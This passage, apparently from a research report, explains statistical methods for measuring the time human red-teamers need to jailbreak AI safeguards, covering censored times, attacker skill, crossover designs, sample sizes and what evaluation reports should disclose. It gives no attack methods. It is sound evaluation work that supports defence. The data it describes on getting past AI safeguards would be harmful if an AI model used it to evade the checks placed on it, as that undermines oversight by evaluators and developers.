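Here *h*(*t*) is the break rate after *t* hours, *x* is 0 for the old system and 1 for the new, and *h*₀(*t*) is the old system's break rate, which can rise and fall in any way. The new system multiplies that rate by e^*β* at every hour. A *β* of −0.69 halves the rate.

The model can estimate *β* without estimating *h*₀(*t*) because it uses only the order of the breaks. Suppose five people are still attacking the old system and eight are still attacking the new one when the next break occurs. If the new system halves the break rate, the chance that the break is on the old system is 5/(5 + 8 × 0.5), or 56%. If the systems are equally strong, it is 5/13, or 38%. The model finds the *β* that best fits all the breaks.

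Halving the break rate doubles the average time only if the rate is constant. If the rate rises in proportion to the hours already worked, a defence that doubles every attacker's time cuts the rate at any given hour to a quarter of its previous value. A report should therefore make clear whether a "twofold improvement" refers to times or to rates.

### Why a group's break rate can fall

The Cox model also assumes that attackers on the same system have the same break rate, unless it includes terms for their differences. Suppose that half of the attackers take 2 hours on average to break the system and the other half take 20, that each attacker's break rate is constant, and that a new defence halves everyone's rate.

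| Hours worked | Fast attackers among those still trying, old system | Breaks per hour, old system | Breaks per hour, new system | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.275 | 0.138 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.180 | 0.113 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.91 |

On the old system, the break rate among attackers still trying falls from 0.275 to about 0.08 by hour six, although no individual has changed. The rate falls because the fast attackers succeed and leave the slow ones to make up the remaining group. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the attackers had become tired or used up their best ideas.

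The last column shows a more serious problem for comparing the two systems. The defence halves every attacker's break rate, but by hour six the two groups' rates differ by only 9%. Fast attackers last longer against the new system, so they make up a larger share of those still trying than in the other group. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but not after attackers began to succeed. An ordinary Cox model would average over these ratios and underestimate the defence's effect.

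When attackers differ, the simple estimate of total time divided by breaks also depends on the time limit. In this example, the true average for the old system is 11 hours, but the estimate averages about 4.4 hours with a two-hour limit, 7.1 hours with a ten-hour limit and 10.3 hours with a 40-hour limit. Including the failures removes most of the distortion from stopping rules, but two tests still need the same time limit to be comparable.

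A frailty model adds a multiplier *z* for each attacker:

*h*(*t*) = *z* · *h*₀(*t*) · e^(*βx*)

The multiplier *z* averages 1 across attackers, so someone with a *z* of 2 breaks every system at twice the average rate. The term "frailty" comes from medicine, where frail patients die sooner. Here, the most "frail" attackers are the most skilled.

Learning has the opposite effect on the group's rate, because it makes each person faster over time. If a group's break rate stays at 0.275 an hour for six hours, the attackers could be identical people who learn nothing, or they could be the mixture of fast and slow attackers in the example, each of whom has become about 5.5 times as fast by hour six. With one time per person, both explanations fit the data equally well.

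Measuring several break times per person, on targets that don't share weaknesses, can separate skill from learning. If the same people are fast on every target, the attackers differ in skill. If everyone is faster on later targets than on earlier ones, after allowing for difficulty, they are learning.

### A mixed model for log times

When each attacker has several times, a mixed model can estimate these influences together:

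log *T* = *m* + *target* + *attacker* + *order* + *session* + *noise*

*m* is the log of a typical time on the old system. The *target* term is zero for the old system and measures the extra difficulty of the new one, so a value of 0.69 means that times double. The *order* term measures how much faster or slower people are on their second target than on their first. The *session* term covers whatever affects everyone working on the same day, such as a slow server.

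The model is "mixed" because it treats some terms as fixed numbers and others as random draws. The target term is fixed because there are only two targets and the evaluator wants to know the difference between them. The attackers are a sample from a larger pool, so the model treats each person's *attacker* term as a draw from a distribution and estimates how widely attackers' speeds vary. This also keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

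*A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025) used a mixed model to analyse how long players at hacking events spent on each website in a challenge. The times varied so much that the researchers inferred they were not normally distributed, a problem that taking logs often reduces. They stopped timing when a player moved to another site, so a short time could mean that the player had succeeded or given up, and a time-to-break analysis has to distinguish these outcomes.

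For a success, the model uses the probability of breaking the target at the recorded time. For a failure, it uses the probability of needing longer than the time spent. Suppose an attacker stops after 10 hours without success, and the noise on the log scale has a standard deviation of 0.5. If this attacker's median time on the target is 20 hours, the chance of failing within 10 hours is 92%. If the median is 5 hours, the chance is 8%. The failure is therefore strong evidence for the longer median.

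Each of the original ten attackers has only one recorded time, so the model reduces to a single bell curve for the log times.

| Treatment of the six failures | Typical time (median of the fitted curve) |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3.9 hours |
| Enter them as breaks at ten hours | 6.9 hours |
| Enter them as longer than ten hours | About 13 hours |

A constant break rate gives nearly the same median, 13.5 hours. The averages differ more, at 19.5 hours with a constant rate and about 25 with the bell curve. The average depends on what would have happened after hour ten, when nobody was attacking. Evaluators should therefore prefer medians, or the share of attackers who succeed by a stated hour, to averages that require extrapolating far beyond the data.

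Both models assume that everyone would succeed eventually. Medical statisticians use "cure models" when some patients will never relapse, and the same models could represent attackers who would never break a target. But a ten-hour test can hardly distinguish someone who needs 200 hours from someone who would never succeed.

### How many attackers are needed to detect a doubling

Suppose the standard deviation of log time is 1 between people and 0.5 within a person, meaning from one attack to another of equal difficulty. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling at the usual 5% significance level. With separate groups, both kinds of variation affect the result, so the variance is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The number of people in each group is:

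*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.25 ÷ (log 2)² ≈ 41

In a crossover, each person's skill cancels out, and the variance of the difference between their two log times is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. The formula becomes (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 ÷ (log 2)², or just over 8. Correcting for the small sample raises this to about 10 people in total, provided there is no carryover.

This eightfold reduction requires each person to be very consistent. A standard deviation of 0.5 means the same person's break times on two equally hard targets typically differ by a factor of less than two. With a constant break rate, luck alone gives a standard deviation of 1.28.

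| Standard deviation within a person | Separate groups | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 in each, 82 in all | About 10 in all |
| 1.28 (constant break rate) | 87 in each, 174 in all | About 55 in all |

The lower row is probably more realistic for universal jailbreaks, where success can depend on one lucky idea. Attacks made up of many small steps should be more predictable, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. An evaluator can also reduce the noise by averaging the log times of several breaks from each person. About seven independent breaks would bring it down from 1.28 to 0.5, but seven uses of the same trick would not be independent.

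These numbers are for studies in which everyone succeeds. When many fail, the number of breaks matters more than the number of people. With constant break rates and equally skilled attackers, detecting a doubling takes about 65 breaks across the two systems. If four in ten attackers succeed overall, that requires about 160 people, and more if their skill differs.

Such a comparison may be unaffordable for the strongest systems. Testing of Anthropic's production classifiers produced one high-risk finding in 1,736 hours. At that rate, comparing them with a successor twice as strong would take around 170,000 hours and cost about $24 million at the hourly rate Zhang and colleagues paid their experts.

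Evaluators can observe more breaks in the same attacker time by using an easier success criterion, such as getting a first forbidden question answered instead of finding a universal jailbreak. The result then applies only to the easier criterion, because a defence might delay single answers without delaying universal jailbreaks, or the reverse.

### What a report should state

A reader can check a before-and-after comparison only if the report includes, for each system:

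- how many people started, how many succeeded, and each person's time, with censored times marked;
- the time limit, and why each unsuccessful person stopped;
- when the clock started, whether the hours come from logs or memory, and how much automated searching ran alongside;
- the success criterion, who or what applied it, and how often attackers could submit answers for grading;
- how the evaluator recruited and paid the attackers, and what they already knew about either system;
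- their tools, their access, and the rules on published attacks;
- the exact version tested, the safeguards switched on, and how often they blocked harmless requests;
- the order of testing, how the evaluator assigned people, and whether they knew which version they had;
- the estimated ratio with its interval, the model behind it, and whether the evaluator chose the analysis beforehand.

Grading rules belong on the list because they can change the break time considerably. Clymer and colleagues describe options ranging from penalising every wrong submission to giving red-teamers the correct answers in advance. In their main design, red-teamers can submit as often as a rate limit allows and see a score each time, which should make attacks faster than for someone who had to test the instructions in a laboratory.

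Much of this overlaps with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities. Under this standard, evaluators who compare a model with people should report how they recruited those people and drew out their performance, how well the people did, and how their test differed from the model's. Evaluators should also report uncertainty measures, the number of runs, the active safeguards and whether the developer registered in advance what would disprove its conclusions.

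A time-to-break report needs to cover attempts that end without success, attackers' prior knowledge of an older version, and the order of testing. STREAM's checklist has no items for these because it covers benchmarks, not red-teaming. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not of the test itself. A comparison that used one practised team and no control would still be weak even if the developer disclosed everything about it.

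Reports often omit the details that matter most for timing. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline and 47 gave its score, but only one stated a time limit for the people taking the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports on leading models against STREAM and found that the industry was weaker at providing sample questions and describing test conditions in detail.

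Guidance on safeguards calls for comparable results but specifies less of the method. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends standardised reporting of how easily attackers can bypass safeguards and how well the model performs once they have. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering the model, because safeguards may differ between platforms. Reporting break times this way would stop a developer from presenting a time measured on its best-protected service as the time for every version.

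NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project to make biological evaluations comparable between organisations, distinguishes what an evaluation examines from what its findings can establish. An evaluation may examine a model, a complete system, a set of safeguards or the effect of AI on human performance. A time-to-break comparison examines attackers and safeguards together, so it needs a control before it can establish anything about the safeguards alone.

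Some details are too sensitive to publish, especially how a successful attack worked. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the public report. The UK AI Security Institute also recommends that third parties either gather the evidence on safeguards or assess what the developer has gathered. Most items on the list don't need this outside review. A table of anonymous attackers with their hours, outcomes and reasons for stopping reveals nothing about how to repeat an attack, and it would let outsiders redo the analysis with different assumptions.
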